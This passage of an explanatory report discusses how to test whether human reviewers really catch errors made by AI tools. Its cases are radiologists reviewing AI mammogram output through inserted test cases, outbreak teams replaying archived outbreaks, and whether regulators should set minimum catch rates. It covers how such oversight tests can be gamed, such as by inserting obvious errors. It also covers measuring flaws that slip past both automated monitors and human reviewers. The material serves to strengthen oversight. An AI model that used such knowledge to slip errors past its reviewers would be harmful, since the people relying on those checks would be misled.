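A test of 81 errors could therefore reveal a serious problem but might not detect a modest decline after an update. It is also too small to measure individual performance precisely. If nine radiologists share the 81 errors equally, each sees nine, and the margin of error for each radiologist is about 30 percentage points either way.

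In a programme that screens 1,000 women a week, 81 errors spread over six months would be about three a week. At 50 seconds each, reading all 81 would take just over an hour. Most of the work would be in collecting the cases, adding them safely to the worklist and analysing the results.

### Staff consent and unusually frequent errors

*Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?*, an article in *Academic Radiology*, reports a survey on using fictional patients to monitor radiologists' performance. Forty-four per cent of respondents opposed the idea, 31 per cent supported it and the rest were neutral. Only 153 of the 1,503 people invited replied, and most worked in academic medicine, so radiologists in general may hold different views.

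The respondents' concerns are useful for planning a test. The most common was time away from clinical work (89 per cent), followed by confusion when a radiologist tries to report an urgent finding for a patient who does not exist (84 per cent). Many also expected radiologists to fear legal liability (72 per cent) or disciplinary action (67 per cent). Nearly all thought the radiologist should receive the results, but only 57 per cent would give them to a radiology supervisor and 6 per cent to a supervisor from outside the field.

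A programme could tell staff in advance that test cases will appear, without saying when, and agree with them who will see the results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a less open study, in which researchers altered 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations without telling the radiologists. Such secrecy may be justified in an approved experiment, but in a permanent service it could make staff distrust both their employer and the software. If the test were entirely voluntary, the least confident staff might opt out, which would make the catch rate look too high.

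Because each radiologist sees so few inserted errors, the programme has little basis for disciplining anyone over the results. But it needs to decide beforehand how to respond to a poor overall result. If radiologists catch only 20 per cent of the missed cancers, the programme may have to reread real examinations and contact some of the women.

Inserting errors also makes mistakes more common than usual. With the earlier invented figures, the programme would screen 26,000 women in six months and the software would miss about 16 cancers, so inserting 81 errors would add five times that number. People tend to find a larger share of targets when they are more common. The *Academic Radiology* article cites simple search tasks in which people found only 70 per cent of targets when these appeared in 1 per cent of images, and it suggests that radiologists are affected mainly when targets are rarer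 than that.

The distortion would probably be modest here, because the test would raise the share of examinations with cancer only from 0.6 to 0.9 per cent. More frequent targets may help readers find real cancers, which is one reason airports use them. But readers might also recall more healthy women, so the programme should compare its ordinary recall rate before and during the test.

### Replaying past outbreaks

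An outbreak team may have to wait weeks to learn whether a live alert was right, so it could replay past outbreaks to give officers immediate feedback. Staff would feed archived articles and posts through the current software in their original order, mixed with routine reports from the same period. Officers who did not work on those outbreaks would review the alerts without knowing what happened next. The team would then measure how many outbreaks the officers found, how many days before official confirmation they did so, and how many false signals they passed on.

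Replaying a famous outbreak would make a poor test, because officers would recognise it. The software's developers may also have trained it on reports of the event, which would make it look better than it is. Archives can lack posts that people have since deleted. The replay should run on a separate copy of the system, because another agency could respond to an old report if it appeared in a shared system such as EIOS.

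Small samples make this check imprecise too. If a test on 20 past outbreaks finds a catch rate near 70 per cent, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 10 points would take 81 cases. If the Robert Koch Institute's team kept finding signals outside EIOS at the same rate, it would need about 40 weeks to collect that many.

A replay covers only outbreaks that somebody eventually noticed. To look for others, the team can choose regions and weeks without alerts at random, wait until the laboratory results and hospital figures are complete, and check whether they show an outbreak. Suppose the tool covers 100 regions, or 5,200 regional weeks a year, and the team checks 500 regional weeks without an alert and finds no outbreaks. The tool could still be missing outbreaks in as many as 0.6 per cent of regional weeks, or about 31 a year. Checking mainly regions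 with weak reporting would find more missed outbreaks for the same effort, but the result would no longer represent the whole area.

The team can also record when it discovered each error. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies note how severe each defect was and whether they found it during review, after review but before release, or after release. For an outbreak, the equivalent stages might be during the officer's review, after the review but before the disease spread, and after it had spread. If more errors turned up at the last stage, that might mean oversight is getting worse or the software is making more errors.

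### What screening programmes already measure

Breast-screening programmes were tracking missed cancers long before they used AI. In England, doctors diagnose an interval cancer in about 3 of every 1,000 women within three years of a normal result, according to *Interval cancers explained in the NHS breast screening programme*. The Swedish trial's rate covers a shorter period, so the two are not directly comparable. PHE Screening's *Consolidated breast screening standards published* (2017) shows that the programme also sets expected rates, so a centre can see when its own figure is unusual.

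Staff count the interval cancers and review the earlier mammograms. Of 100 interval cancers reviewed, 80 followed a normal mammogram, 13 would have been missed by most readers, and 7 would have been detected by most readers. If a centre screened 52,000 women a year, about 156 of them would later have an interval cancer, and most readers would have detected only about 11 of those cancers on the earlier mammogram. The review is therefore a much better measure of readers' performance than the total number of interval cancers.

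In England, *Breast screening reporting, classification and monitoring of interval cancers* also requires each service to name someone to coordinate the identification and review of interval cancers, and women can ask what the review found. The *Breast screening interval cancer review flowchart* sets out the steps for each case, including when staff must be open with the woman about a failure. The mammogram procedure suggested earlier would add the software's output to each of these reviews.

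Australia's programme gives feedback to individual radiologists. One radiologist interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* described receiving a report every three months with the number of examinations read, the recall rate, and the cancers found and missed. New radiologists must complete 2,000 practice readings before reporting mammograms on their own. A programme could use this practice period to see how a new reader responds to the software, although 2,000 ordinary examinations would contain only about a dozen cancers.

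Reviews of this kind can have consequences for the programme. In the *BreastCheck Interval Cancer Report 2020* (2020), from Ireland's health service, the HSE, the chairman of the expert group lists litigation, cost-effectiveness and radiologist recruitment among the issues to address. A test that revealed a low catch rate could raise the same issues, so a hospital has a reason not to run one unless a regulator requires it.

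### Should regulators require a minimum catch rate?

Several recent works argue that organisations should have to prove that their oversight has an effect. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, advise readers who see the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what difference the person makes and what evidence supports the claim. They cite an analysis of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for "explicit tests of reviewing power" to expose "fictional human oversight", in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently.

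*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a 2022 study by Ben Green, who compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people work with computers. Green concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. The book therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a human check works. It recommends deciding in advance what result would count as proof, and reports that its author's own approval queue failed the audit.

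These arguments support compulsory testing more directly than they support any particular pass mark. Supporters of a minimum score can point to airports, many of which, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues, withdraw screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate until they have had more training and passed a test. The average hit rate at the airport they studied was 88 per cent. A minimum would also address the concern, raised in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant and an organisation could justify it afterwards as the best available.

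However, a catch rate depends on how hard the errors are to spot. A hospital could pass by inserting obvious errors, or by telling its radiologists to recall far more women. Better software could also lower the rate. Suppose the software misses 10 cancers and the radiologists catch 6 of them, leaving 4 undetected. An update then detects 6 of the 10, including 5 that the radiologists would have caught anyway. The software now misses 4 cancers and the radiologists catch 1, so their catch rate falls from 60 to 25 per cent even though the number of undetected cancers falls from 4 to 3.

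*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that policymakers use a measure that avoids this problem, the share of deliberately inserted flaws that escape both automated monitors and human reviewers. In the screening example, that measure would correctly show an improvement after the update.

Chance also affects which programmes pass. If programmes must catch at least 70 per cent of 81 inserted errors, one with a true catch rate of 75 per cent would fail about 14 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 65 per cent would pass about 18 per cent of the time. A larger test would reduce these mistakes, but small clinics would struggle to pay for it.

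Regulators could instead require evidence of a sound process. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, comes close to a compromise. It says organisations should document their testing method, sample size, and target accuracy and tolerance, and report the results to senior management. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers give reviewers deliberately misleading information. Each organisation chooses its own target, so two hospitals could set very different ones.

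For breast screening, a regulator could make results comparable by giving every programme the same confidential test cases and requiring each to report its catch rate, false recalls and undetected cancers. Any thresholds set today would be largely guesses, but after a few rounds the regulator would know what good programmes achieve and could set a minimum catch rate and a limit on false recalls. Outbreak teams have too few comparable events for a fixed minimum to be fair, so a regulator could reasonably ask them to replay past outbreaks, audit quiet periods and publish what they missed.
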